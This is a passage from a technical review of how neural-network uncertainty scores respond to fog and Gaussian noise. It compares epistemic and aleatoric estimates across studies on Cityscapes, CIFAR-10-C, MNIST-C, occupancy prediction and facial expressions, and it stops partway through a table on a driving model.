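| Evidential network | 70.8 → 51.0 | 5.0 → 14.3 | 51.1 → 67.1 |

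Here a pixel is flagged if its entropy is above the median for its image, so a random score would flag half of the wrong pixels. The evidential network did barely better than that on clear images. Its flagged share improved in fog but was still the lowest. The sub-ensemble's uncertainty was best at picking out errors, while test-time augmentation gave the most accurate labels in fog but worse calibration than the plain network. (The flagged shares aren't comparable with those from 2024. In the earlier study, a change from the mean to the median raised the single network's share on clear images from 0.59 to 0.85.)

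The large-scale pretraining did not make these networks robust to fog. They lost 20 to 23 points of mIoU, compared with about 13 for the single network in the 2024 study. The architectures and training differ, so the comparison is rough, but the scores need to be checked in fog even when the encoder is better.

The training method can also change the uncertainty more than it changes the predictions. In *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy*, Landgraf, Hillemann and Ulrich (2025) compared a supervised network, trained only on labelled images, with a semi-supervised one that also learned from its own predictions on unlabelled images. In one scene from the densest fog, both networks mistook the same region for a building, but only the supervised network was highly uncertain there. Across the fog tests, the semi-supervised network was more accurate but flagged only about 60%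 of its wrong pixels as uncertain, compared with roughly 85% for the supervised network.

Landgraf and Ulrich (2026), in *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, found that CutMix had the opposite effect. This training method pastes patches of one training image, with their labels, into another. It hardly changed accuracy in fog, but in most of the networks it improved calibration and made the uncertainty estimates more useful.

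### A feature-density score for driving

None of the Foggy Cityscapes results includes a separate epistemic score. *OCCUQ* (Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues, 2025) reports one for 3D occupancy prediction. In this task, a network uses images from six cameras around a car to predict what fills the surrounding space. It divides the space into 640,000 half-metre cubes and gives each cube one of 17 classes, including "unoccupied".

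The method applies Deep Deterministic Uncertainty to individual cubes, treating low feature density as epistemic uncertainty. Heidrich and colleagues replaced the last part of an existing network with layers that use residual connections and spectral normalisation, and fitted the Gaussians to up to 200 million cubes per class. They assumed that the residual connections in the earlier part of the network, which had no spectral normalisation, would keep different inputs apart.

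They tested the score on MultiCorrupt, a corrupted version of the driving dataset nuScenes, using five corruptions, including fog and missing cameras, at three severities. For each scene they averaged the score over all the cubes and measured how well this average separated corrupted scenes from clean ones. In a second test they corrupted only the front camera and looked at the region it covers. The table gives AUROC in percent, where 50 is chance.

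| Method | Score | Whole scene | Front-camera region | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCCUQ | Feature density | 80.2 | 57.8 | 0.45 s |
| Ensemble of five | Total entropy | 69.6 | 55.3 | 2.11 s |
| Monte Carlo dropout, five runs | Total entropy | 63.0 | 51.2 | 2.11 s |
| Single network | Top probability | 55.4 | 50.2 | 0.42 s |
| Single network | Entropy | 54.1 | 50.0 | 0.42 s |

Feature density detected corrupted scenes best and added almost no extra time, but it was still far from reliable. A threshold that classifies 95% of one group of scenes correctly would misclassify 56% of the other. When only one camera was affected, feature density did little better than chance at locating the corruption, which is a serious limitation for a car that has to decide which direction it can't trust.

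The score also helped correct the network's confidence. A standard remedy for overconfidence divides the network's logits by a fixed number, the temperature, which brings the probabilities closer together. Heidrich and colleagues instead raised the temperature for scenes with a high epistemic score. On corrupted scenes, this cut the calibration error from 0.035 with a fixed temperature to 0.017. A similar adjustment might help the vision-language models, whose confidence stops falling too soon, if their features still reflect the fog.

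These figures are all averages over the five corruptions, so they don't show how the score did in fog alone. A separate plot for snow shows that the densities for clean and corrupted scenes hardly overlapped at the highest severity.

### Is any of the rise specifically epistemic?

OCCUQ comes closest to the expected response to fog, in which the epistemic score rises and the aleatoric score stays level. Feature density reached an AUROC of 80, while entropy, which the method uses as its aleatoric score, was near chance in the original network. But these figures are averages that include missing cameras as well as fog. When a camera is missing, the remaining images may not show what is in front of it, and no amount of training would reveal it, so a good aleatoric score should rise. The near-chance result for entropy may therefore mean that the aleatoric score is insensitive, not that the method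 has separated the two kinds of uncertainty.

The comparison with the ensemble also doesn't show whether fog raises epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty, because Heidrich and colleagues used the ensemble's total entropy and did not report its mutual information. The Foggy Cityscapes studies did not report mutual information either. The 2026 comparison by Landgraf and colleagues reports only entropy-based results, even for the evidential network, whose vacuity is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. The vision-language study measured no epistemic score, and its images in the thickest fog held no usable information, so the uncertainty there was aleatoric.

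Some independent evidence supports reading low density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large subsets of Dirty-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The density-based uncertainty correlated strongly with an ensemble's mutual information, while entropy stayed roughly constant. The scores should behave this way as a model learns more about familiar kinds of images, but this result doesn't show that density falls only for epistemic reasons when an image is corrupted.

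Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, interpret a very similar measurement in the opposite way. They fit a single Gaussian to the features of all their reference images and treat a large Mahalanobis distance from its centre as aleatoric, reasoning that blur, occlusion and noise push features away from their typical values. Their epistemic score depends on an image's nearest neighbours in feature space and on how consistent the features are from layer to layer. On pedestrian videos, the two scores were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.048). This is weak evidence for their interpretation, because they chose the weights in the epistemic score partly to reduce this correlation.

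A foggy image with unusual features would therefore count as epistemically uncertain in OCCUQ but could count as aleatorically uncertain under Kumar and colleagues' method. The distance alone isn't enough to tell which label is right. Retraining the network on foggy images, as in the dark-and-bright example, would show how much of its error, and how much of the rise in its score, could be removed with more data.

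## How do confidence and uncertainty scores respond to Gaussian noise?

Two studies that report an epistemic score both found that Gaussian noise raises it, contrary to the usual expectation that the aleatoric score rises and the epistemic score stays about level. Few experiments report both scores on noisy images, so direct tests of this expectation are rare. Confidence can stay high in noise even when accuracy collapses.

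### Epistemic scores on noisy images

Caprio and colleagues tested their credal methods on 2,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images. They added clipped Gaussian noise with *σ* = 0.2 and, in a separate test, moved the same digits three pixels to the right. None of the networks had trained on corrupted images. The AUROC in the table measures how well the epistemic score separates altered digits from the originals.

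| System | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noise | AUROC, noise | Accuracy, moved | AUROC, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three evidential networks | 98.1% | 47.9% | 0.934 | 61.7% | 0.925 |
| Three Bayesian networks | 97.5% | 90.3% | 0.788 | 59.7% | 0.875 |
| IDEC (one evidential network) | 97.3% | 50.5% | 0.841 | 53.2% | 0.880 |

For the three evidential networks, the epistemic score's AUROC for noise was 0.934, slightly higher than for the moved digits. It would be about 0.5 if noise left the score unchanged. Moving a digit hides almost none of the digit, so the resulting uncertainty is almost purely epistemic.

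Most of the evidential networks' uncertainty on the noisy digits was probably epistemic too. The Bayesian networks, whose weights are random variables, classified 90.3% of the same digits correctly, so the images still contained enough information for at least that accuracy. A better model could have removed at least 42 of the evidential networks' 52 percentage points of error. A high epistemic score was therefore correct, even though Gaussian noise caused the uncertainty.

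Caprio and colleagues did not report the aleatoric score for the corrupted digits, and they caution that these tests don't measure the true amount of either uncertainty. IDEC's result is especially hard to interpret because its epistemic score depends only on one network's predicted probabilities. Its AUROC of 0.841 shows that noise changed those probabilities, but an aleatoric score based on the same probabilities could have detected the change too. The team had set the width of IDEC's intervals using clean digits, and that width became unsuitable under noise. The average gap between the intervals and the three evidential networks' predictions grew from 0.023 on clean digits to 0.347 on noisy ones.

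Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise with a very different score for visual grounding, the task of finding the object that an instruction refers to, such as "the blue mug". In *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, they left the vision-language model unchanged and built a separate estimator that looks up similar cases with known correct answers. The aleatoric score is high if there are many similar cases but the model often got them wrong. The epistemic score is high if there are few similar cases.

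The estimator gives each stored case a weight that shrinks as exp(−10*d*), where *d* is its visual distance from the new image. (Two other distances, which involve the text, work in the same way.) If noise adds 0.1 to the visual distance of every case, each one counts only 37% as much as before. Suppose the stored cases had been worth 20 similar examples, with the model right on 90% of them. They are now worth about 7. In a simplified version of the method, the epistemic score is

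*p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* + 1)

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the effective number of cases. It rises from 0.004 to 0.011. The two scores add up to *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.09, so the aleatoric score falls slightly, from 0.086 to 0.079. In this example, noise has the opposite effect on both scores from the usual expectation.

In the experiment, the epistemic score rose as Gaussian noise got stronger. It also rose when the researchers blacked out parts of the image, added typos to the instruction or rephrased it in uncommon words. They interpret this as the estimator detecting unfamiliar inputs. Because the score rises under all four changes, it can't be used to identify noise in particular. Their plots don't include the aleatoric score.

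Zhang and colleagues also kept the vision-language model's answers fixed by obtaining them from the original inputs and adding noise only to the estimator's inputs. The epistemic score rose even though the answers were as reliable as before. It measured how unfamiliar the noisy image was to the estimator, not how much the model had yet to learn about the task.

### Noise as a covariate shift

Noise that is absent from the training set is a covariate shift, just as unfamiliar fog is. An error of 0.1 in a single pixel value is not unusual, but noise changes all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Before clipping, the distance between the clean image and the noisy one is about *σ*√3072. When *σ* is 0.1, this distance is about 5.5, the same as if ten black pixels had been turned white.

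Whether a change to an image alters a network's answer depends on the direction of the change as well as the distance. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) measured how far several mild changes moved an image and how often they changed a network's answer. The table gives the averages for four ImageNet-pretrained networks, each with a new final layer, on CIFAR-10 and a set of retinal scans.

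| Change | Distance, CIFAR-10 | Answers changed, CIFAR-10 | Distance, retinal scans | Answers changed, retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% brighter | 19.1 | 2.8% | 8.3 | 3.7% |
| Gaussian noise, *σ* = 0.01 | 2.6 | 6.1% | 2.6 | 21.9% |

The Gaussian noise was very weak, with a typical error of 2.5 on a scale of 256 brightness levels. On CIFAR-10, it altered the images about a seventh as much as the added brightness did, but it changed more than twice as many predictions. On the retinal scans, it changed six times as many predictions as the added brightness did. Brightness probably affected the networks less because training photographs already vary a lot in brightness.

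Lost information probably does not explain the changed answers on CIFAR-10. Kalita and Singh gave a vision-language model 360 altered natural images, including some from CIFAR-10, and it identified the original class every time. They did not repeat this check on the retinal scans.

Random errors can also push a network's features in a consistent direction. Suppose a filter in the first layer detects edges by subtracting each pixel from its neighbour, and the network then sets negative results to zero, a very common step. In a plain blue sky, the difference is zero everywhere. Noise with *σ* = 0.1 makes it vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.14. Setting the negative values to zero stops the errors from cancelling out and raises the average response from zero to 0.056. The filter then produces a faint edge response across the sky, of almost the same strength in every noisy picture.

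Such a shift would help explain how an epistemic score can detect noise so reliably. If the features of noisy images all move the same way, they can end up in a region with few training images, where density-based scores and ensemble disagreement can both rise.

Clipping also consistently reduces contrast on MNIST. The digits are nearly white on a black background, so after clipping, noise can only brighten a black pixel or darken a white one. With *σ* = 0.2, black pixels rise to 0.08 on average and white ones drop to 0.92. The average contrast between them falls by 16%, as it would in thin fog. Caprio and colleagues' test therefore changed the average image as well as adding random variation around it.

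The position of the shifted features depends on the network, and the balance between the two scores may too. In *Looking at the posterior*, Linander, Balabanov and colleagues (2022) trained ensembles of three architectures: a simple fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer. They tested the ensembles on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images with impulse noise, which turned up to 30% of the pixels, chosen at random, white or black. They used the same formulas for both scores in every ensemble, but whether the scores attributed the uncertainty to the model or to the data depended on the architecture.

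Some of that disagreement may reflect how well each network had learned the task. On the greyscale CIFAR-10 images without noise, accuracy ranged from 46% for the fully connected network to 74% for the convolutional one. Impulse noise also differs from Gaussian noise, because it destroys the affected pixels rather than changing every pixel by a limited amount. Even so, the result is a reason not to generalise from one architecture's response to noise.

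### Confidence that stays too high

Unfamiliar features don't always lower confidence. A noisy image can fall deep inside the region that a network assigns to the wrong class, and the network then gives that class a high probability.

Kalita and Singh measured the gap between confidence and accuracy on 14 publicly released CIFAR-10 networks, using the four noise corruptions in the full CIFAR-10-C set: Gaussian, photon, impulse and speckle noise. On average, mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38. Noise inflated confidence more than any other family of corruptions in the benchmark, even though the benchmark's Gaussian noise only ranges from *σ* = 0.04 to 0.10. As with the dark-and-bright classifier in heavy noise, an aleatoric score calculated from these overconfident probabilities will be too low.

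Kalita and Singh also tried to detect the errors by running the network on a slightly altered copy of each image. They scored each prediction by whether the label stayed the same and how much the confidence changed. Under noise, the most useful alteration was a light blur. A score based on the blur alone separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin, the gap between the network's two highest logits.

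The blur averages neighbouring pixels, and the filter used leaves about 64% of the noise's standard deviation. If such a small reduction changes the answer, the noise probably caused the original answer. If the new answer is correct, the noisy image still contained the necessary information, so the original error was epistemic.

The check is less useful when the kind of noise is not known in advance. Kalita and Singh trained a simple model to combine the ordinary confidence scores with the results of six such alterations. Adding the alterations raised the AUROC under noise by 0.13 when the model was trained on labelled examples of the same noise, by 0.067 when it was trained on other kinds of noise, and by 0.002 when it was trained only on blur, weather and other non-noise corruptions. On clean images, a score based on the six alterations did slightly worse than confidence alone (0.904 against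 0.920).

*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) studies robots that recognise human activities from sequences of sensor data and act alone only when the entropy of the prediction is low enough. On EGO4D, one of its datasets, the classifier sorted first-person recordings into seven activities with 63.5% accuracy. Gaussian noise changed the mean entropy by less than 0.8%, even at the strongest of five levels, *σ* = 0.5. With a fixed entropy threshold, a robot would probably have acted alone about as often in heavy noise as in clean conditions.

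Whether that would be dangerous depends on how many more mistakes the classifier made, and Gaus and colleagues don't report its accuracy in this noise. Accuracy may well have held up, because a model that combines many frames can average out much of the noise. In that case, there was no reason for the entropy to rise. Their *σ* also isn't directly comparable with the pixel noise in the other experiments, because the classifier combines several types of data.

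The researchers contrast the score's flat response to noise with its response to deleted frames, and suggest that it is more sensitive to loss of temporal structure than to small errors in the data. The evidence for this on EGO4D is weak, since deleting half the frames raised the mean entropy by only 1.2%, from 0.803 to 0.813.

### Telling a network how noisy its input is

A standard network has no input that could mark a pixel as unreliable. In the dark-and-bright example, the correct probability of "bright" for a reading of 0.6 is above 0.999 if the sensor's typical error is 0.08, and 0.59 if it is 0.38. The classifier receives only the reading, so it has to give the same answer in both cases.

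A network that receives a whole image could estimate the noise from the speckle, but it would need noisy training images to learn how. Kendall and Gal's predicted variance doesn't account for noise in the input, because it describes how much the answers vary for a given input and treats that input as exact.

An obvious remedy is to supply the noise level as a second input. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* (Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, 2025) tests networks that take an image and an array of the same size representing its noise. The networks were trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, at a noise level of 0.1 and tested at levels from 0 to 0.3. A network that had learned what the second input meant should have become less confident as the noise level rose.

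Confidence fell for an ensemble of five networks and for Flipout, a method that learns a bell curve for each weight and draws new weights from those curves on every run. It hardly changed for an ordinary network, Monte Carlo dropout or a variant that randomly removes weights instead of signals. Results were similar on a toy problem with two-dimensional points. But when the toy networks were trained on up to five noise levels, most methods learned to ignore the second input.

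A model could reasonably learn to ignore the stated noise level in this set-up. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich changed only that level, which was the second input, and always supplied the original, clean data in the first, so using the level could not improve the predictions. The fall in confidence after training on a single level may have been a reaction to unfamiliar values in the second input, which would make the uncertainty epistemic. This is a guess, because the study did not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A stricter test would add real noise of the stated strength to the images, so that higher levels led to more errors.

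### Errors-in-variables models

Statisticians have long had a more principled way to handle unreliable inputs, the errors-in-variables model. It treats the true input as unknown:

observed input = true input + input error

answer = *f*(true input) + error in the answer

An ordinary network leaves out the first line and applies *f* directly to the observed input. *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning* (2021) adds the first line to Bayesian networks that predict numbers. The paper argues that this separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty more completely, since deep learning usually treats aleatoric uncertainty as ambiguity in the label alone.

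If the input errors are small and we hold the network's weights fixed, the variance of the prediction is roughly

*σ*ᵧ² + (slope of *f*)² × *σ*ₓ²

Here *σ*ₓ is the typical input error and *σ*ᵧ is the typical error in the answer. Under the definitions used here, both terms are aleatoric, because more training wouldn't make this reading more precise.

The same input error can be harmless where the slope is shallow and serious where it is steep. For example, a camera might estimate the distance to a car in metres as 1,500 divided by the car's height in the image in pixels. A car 50 pixels tall is 30 m away, and a typical error of 2 pixels shifts the estimate by about 1.2 m. A car 15 pixels tall is 100 m away, and the same error shifts the estimate by about 13 m.

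A network that predicts variance could learn this pattern from examples with the same noise. An errors-in-variables model can calculate the pattern for a new noise level, because *σ*ₓ appears explicitly in the model and engineers can change it without retraining. For a real camera, they could calculate *σ*ₓ from the formula for photon and read noise at the current ISO setting.

Classifiers need a slightly different calculation. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Classification with Noise in Discrete Inputs* (2023) covers the case where input errors follow a discrete distribution, so the true input has a limited number of possible values. The natural approach is to average the classifier's predictions over the possible true inputs, weighting each prediction by how likely its input is.

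For example, a classifier might give "car" a probability of 0.99 if a shape has a lit tail light and 0.01 if it doesn't. The sensor reading indicates that the light is on, but with this much noise there is a 20% chance that the reading is wrong. The averaged probability is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.79, and the entropy rises from 0.08 to 0.73 bits. If every member of an ensemble makes the same calculation, the expected entropy rises by the same amount and the mutual information stays at zero. Researchers usually expect this response to noise, and it doesn't require noisy training images.

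The calculation is much harder for a photograph, where the possible true inputs are all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one. Determining which of these are plausible requires a good denoiser, which also has to be trained on data. Adding more random noise to the observed picture wouldn't generate clean pictures, because it would double the variance of the noise and take the image even further from the training set.

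## Does one estimator respond differently to fog and to noise?

If the usual expectation held, any good estimator would show a crossover, with epistemic scores higher in fog and aleatoric scores higher in noise. Few studies test this by reporting both scores for one model under both corruptions. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) does, and its tables show the expected crossover only once, by a small margin, and the opposite pattern more often.

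Three other studies test one model on several corruptions and answer part of the question. A 2021 study of Bayesian networks and a 2026 study of a driving model include fog but don't report separate scores. Only a 2026 study of facial expressions reports them, and it didn't test fog.

### Both scores for both corruptions

Caprio, Dutta and colleagues trained four Bayesian neural networks on each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (images of house numbers). They corrupted the test images at five severities and grouped the results into low (severity 1), medium (2 and 3) and high (4 and 5) corruption.

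They calculated the two scores in three ways. For the single most accurate network, they drew 20 sets of weights and applied the entropy split. For an ensemble of all four networks, they used the variance split. Their own credal method takes the entropy of each of the four networks' predictions. The lowest entropy is the aleatoric score, and the difference between the highest and lowest is the epistemic score. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10-C at low, medium and high severity.

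| Method and score | Clean | Fog | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, epistemic | 0.151 | 0.155, 0.199, 0.321 | 0.268, 0.359, 0.380 |
| Single network, aleatoric | 0.179 | 0.187, 0.246, 0.397 | 0.292, 0.388, 0.412 |
| Credal, epistemic | 0.102 | 0.104, 0.122, 0.154 | 0.145, 0.169, 0.176 |
| Credal, aleatoric | 0.031 | 0.033, 0.045, 0.090 | 0.066, 0.099, 0.102 |
| Ensemble, epistemic | 0.008 | 0.008, 0.009, 0.013 | 0.012, 0.016, 0.016 |
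| Ensemble, aleatoric | 0.076 | 0.076, 0.072, 0.060 | 0.065, 0.056, 0.055 |

For the single network and the credal method, noise raised both scores more than fog did at every severity. But equal severity levels do not mean equally degraded images, and the noise was harsher here. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues also measured accuracy after rejecting the most uncertain predictions. Averaged over a range of rejection rates, the single network's accuracy was 0.61 in Gaussian noise and 0.75 in fog.

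A fairer comparison is between the aleatoric scores in severe fog and at the noise level that produces the same epistemic score. The single network's epistemic score in severe fog is 0.321. Interpolating between its results for low and medium noise gives an aleatoric score of about 0.35 at that epistemic score, compared with 0.397 in fog. For the credal method, the matched aleatoric scores are 0.078 for noise and 0.090 for fog. At equal epistemic scores, fog therefore produced slightly more aleatoric uncertainty than noise, the opposite of what was expected. The gaps are small, and the tables give no margins of error for the scores.

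The other datasets give mixed results. The next table shows the high-severity scores, with fog before the slash and noise after it. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST tests did not include Gaussian noise, so those rows use impulse noise.

| Dataset | Single network, epistemic | Single network, aleatoric | Credal, epistemic | Credal, aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.321 / 0.380 | 0.397 / 0.412 | 0.154 / 0.176 | 0.090 / 0.102 |
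| SVHN-C | 0.599 / 0.655 | 0.704 / 0.586 | 0.181 / 0.182 | 0.135 / 0.103 |
| MNIST-C | 0.826 / 0.766 | 0.361 / 0.379 | 0.190 / 0.181 | 0.166 / 0.158 |
| Fashion-MNIST-C | 0.448 / 0.675 | 0.237 / 0.276 | 0.187 / 0.202 | 0.129 / 0.111 |

The single network produces the expected crossover on MNIST-C, where fog has the higher epistemic score and noise has the higher aleatoric score. Neither method produces it for any other pairing of fog with a type of noise, at any severity. On SVHN-C, the single network clearly produces the reverse, with noise higher on the epistemic score and fog higher on the aleatoric score. The credal method also produces the reverse on Fashion-MNIST-C and, by a very small margin, on SVHN-C.

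The reversal on SVHN-C fits a wider pattern in the single network's scores. Of the 18 corruptions in that test, the four kinds of noise produced the four highest epistemic scores at high severity. The highest aleatoric scores came from defocus blur (1.33), reduced contrast (1.21) and Gaussian blur (1.15), while Gaussian noise came ninth with 0.59. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10-C, where reduced contrast had the highest aleatoric score and all four kinds of noise were among the top five for epistemic uncertainty.

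One possible reason is that blurred or faded images are smooth, like parts of many training images, so different draws of the weights give similarly uncertain predictions. Noise adds patterns that the training images never contained, and the draws may respond to those patterns differently. If so, fog would have a similar effect to reduced contrast, because it fades the image.

### What the three methods count

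The ensemble's aleatoric score falls as corruption gets worse, under both fog and noise. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues call this counterintuitive and treat it as a weakness of the ensemble. A simpler explanation may be that higher scores mean less uncertainty. If the "variance" of a prediction is the variance of its ten class probabilities, it is 0.09 when one class has all the probability and 0 when every class has 0.1. The ensemble's scores on clean images, between 0.063 and 0.083, are near the top of that range. A score computed this way would measure how concentrated a prediction is, so it should fall as the prediction spreads out.

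Another of their tests supports this reading. When the networks trained on CIFAR-10 received MNIST digits, the ensemble's aleatoric score detected the unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.104, far below chance. Reversing the score would give 0.896, better than the ensemble's epistemic score at 0.805. The ensemble's aleatoric row is therefore poor evidence that real ensembles become less aleatorically uncertain in fog.

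The credal scores have a different problem, which is clearest in the MNIST fog results. Between clean digits and severe fog, the single network's epistemic score rose from 0.198 to 0.826, while the credal epistemic score rose only from 0.188 to 0.190. The credal aleatoric score nearly tripled, from 0.057 to 0.166, so anyone who had only the credal scores would conclude that the fog had caused purely aleatoric uncertainty.

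The definitions probably explain much of this contrast. Each of the four predictions in the credal method is an average over many draws of one network's weights. If those draws disagree in fog, the average spreads out and its entropy rises. The entropy split counts that disagreement as epistemic. The credal method takes the lowest of the four entropies as aleatoric, so the disagreement raises its aleatoric score if all four networks are affected.

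The credal epistemic score can also miss disagreement between the networks. If one network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.98 and another gives it 0.02, their entropies are equal and the score is zero, although the entropy gap over the full set of probabilities between them is the 0.86 bits calculated earlier. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that they report only a lower bound and that the true value may be higher by up to log 4, or about 0.6 by their figure, which is more than three times the largest credal epistemic score on CIFAR-10-C. The upper and lower bounds do follow the same trend, as they argue, but the true value can move between them.

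The paper concludes that its method separates the two kinds of uncertainty better than the alternatives. Its main evidence is that both credal scores tend to rise with corruption severity, and that the aleatoric score rises especially strongly on unfamiliar datasets. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on MNIST, the aleatoric score was 4.6 times its clean value, while the epistemic score was 1.8 times its own. These results show that the scores respond to corruption and unfamiliar images, but not that they separate the two kinds of uncertainty. For that, the epistemic score would have to rise more than the aleatoric score when the images are unfamiliar.

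### Random weights in fog and noise

An older result helps explain why noise can raise a Bayesian network's epistemic score. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues compared Bayesian networks with ordinary ones on corrupted images in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which takes a lot of computation but samples a network's weights much more accurately than the usual approximations. On clean images, the Bayesian networks did at least as well as the ordinary ones.

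On MNIST-C, the accuracy of one convolutional Bayesian network fell to chance in fog, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90%. The Bayesian network also fell to chance when the images became brighter, and it performed badly under Gaussian and impulse noise. On CIFAR-10-C, noise was the main weakness of the Bayesian networks. At severity 4, they did worse than a single ordinary network on all four kinds of noise.

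The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, with a value of zero. A weight attached to a corner pixel is always multiplied by zero in training, so the training data provide no information about what it should be. A Bayesian network therefore leaves that weight at its prior, the distribution it had before training, and each draw gives it a new random value. Ordinary training includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes the unused weight to zero. When a corruption brightens the corner, the change has no effect on the ordinary network, but the Bayesian network multiplies it by a random number.

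Fog and noise can have effects of the same size through this mechanism. Suppose a neuron is connected to 100 always-black pixels by random weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, the value in the study's Gaussian prior. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 typically changes the neuron's input by 0.1 × 0.5 × √100 = 0.5. Fog that brightens all 100 pixels by 0.5 changes the input by 0.5 times the sum of the weights. That sum is typically 0.1 × √100 = 1, so the change is again about 0.5. In both cases the change differs between draws of the weights, so the draws can disagree and the mutual information can rise.

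Izmailov and colleagues prove a more general version that doesn't require constant pixels. If some weighted sum of the pixels is the same in every training image, the data don't constrain the weights in that direction, so those weights also keep their prior. In a convolutional network, whose filters scan small patches, the same holds for a weighted sum of a patch's pixels that is constant across all patches. Noise changes pixels independently and breaks nearly all such regularities. Shifting a digit sideways leaves the patches almost unchanged, and the Bayesian networks performed well on shifted digits.

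To test the explanation, Izmailov and colleagues designed a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training images hardly vary. It made the Bayesian networks much more robust to noise on CIFAR-10-C, but it helped little with the convolutional network on MNIST, where the fog collapse occurred. For that network, they proposed another prior, which limits the sum of a filter's weights, to deal with corruptions that change the average brightness. Brightening every pixel in a patch by the same amount changes a filter's output by that amount times the sum of its weights, so this prior addresses the main effect of fog on a black background.

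The result doesn't apply equally to all Bayesian networks. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues used mean-field variational inference, a common approximation that gives each weight an independent bell curve. Izmailov and colleagues show that this approximation usually cannot represent the troublesome directions, although it reproduces the problem with always-black pixels. In their test of a fully connected network on MNIST, accuracy in Gaussian noise was 43.2% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 62.5% with the approximation and 70.6% for an ordinary network. On brightened images, the approximation was the most accurate at 68.9%, compared with 22.3% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 50.6% for the ordinary network.

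The approximate networks in the 2023 study also performed poorly on MNIST fog. After rejecting uncertain predictions, the single network had an average accuracy of 0.34 and the ensemble 0.36, compared with almost 1.00 for the ensemble in photon noise. This measure differs from plain accuracy, but the results suggest that the difficulty with fog was not specific to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

Izmailov and colleagues did not report separate epistemic and aleatoric scores, so the rise in disagreement is inferred from their mechanism. A high epistemic score would be accurate in one sense, because the data left those weights undetermined. They argue, however, that a good uncertainty estimate should not indicate near-total ignorance about a slightly corrupted image that people still easily recognise. The ordinary ensemble shows that a usable prediction was possible.

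### Noise and contrast in pictures of faces

An ensemble of ordinary networks can also give epistemic scores that respond strongly to noise. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) trained five copies of DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, to recognise facial expressions. They used the entropy split and tested the ensemble on clean faces and on the same faces under eleven corruptions. Fog was not included, and the most similar corruption was a change of contrast.

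The epistemic score separated corrupted faces from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.688 for impulse noise and 0.657 for Gaussian noise, but only 0.531, close to chance, for the change of contrast. By the usual expectation, noise should have been among the hardest corruptions for this score to detect. The contrast result suggests that fading alone may leave an ensemble's members in agreement, as in the dark-and-bright example. It doesn't establish how the score would respond to fog, which also adds brightness and, in ImageNet-C, a cloud pattern.

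Inoshita and Ueno also measured how far the average of a set of images was from that of the clean test faces. The squared distance was 231 for fairly strong Gaussian noise (severity 4) and 111 for faces from a different dataset, converted to the same greyscale format. By this measure, adding noise shifted the images more than switching datasets did. The epistemic score followed the same pattern, with an AUROC of only 0.538 on the different dataset.

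The two scores detected shifts almost equally well, with a mean AUROC of 0.599 for the epistemic score and 0.587 for the aleatoric one. If the aleatoric score responded only to ambiguity in the faces, its AUROC should have been near 0.5 for any corruption that left the expression readable. Inoshita and Ueno accept that both scores rise under corruption. They don't give the aleatoric AUROC for each corruption, so readers can't tell whether noise raised that score more than the change of contrast did.

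They claim a weaker separation, in which each score is better than the other at its own task. Ten people had labelled the expression on each face, so the researchers could compare the aleatoric score with how much the labellers disagreed. Its rank correlation with that disagreement was 0.657, compared with 0.586 for the epistemic score. This is better evidence than the shift-detection result, because the confidence intervals for the two correlations don't overlap. But the epistemic score's correlation is high enough that it must still be measuring a good deal of ambiguity.

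The difference had some practical value. Inoshita and Ueno mixed equal numbers of clean and corrupted faces and set each score's threshold to reject 70% of the corrupted ones. The epistemic score then kept 18.0% of the ambiguous clean faces, about 1.8 times the 9.8% kept by a single network's confidence. It still rejected more than four-fifths of these faces, which it should have kept.

### A driving model in fog and noise

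Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested fog and noise on the same driving scenes, but the model they used doesn't produce an epistemic or aleatoric score. That model, Alpamayo R1, has 10 billion parameters. It uses several camera views to plan a path for the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short explanation of its decision. They ran it on 1,996 scenes and compared its output on clean images with its output under four levels of Gaussian noise and two of fog. They estimated visibility at roughly 500 m in the light fog and 100 m in the heavy fog.

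The average error in the table is the mean distance between the planned path and the path the car took. An explanation counts as changed if even one word differs. The last column gives the AUROC for using changes in the explanation's wording to detect changes of more than 5 m in the path.

| Condition | Average error | Explanations changed | Large path changes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.00 m | n/a | n/a | n/a |
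| Noise, *σ* = 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% | 0.873 |
| Noise, *σ* = 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% | 0.744 |
| Noise, *σ* = 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 61.0% | 0.717 |
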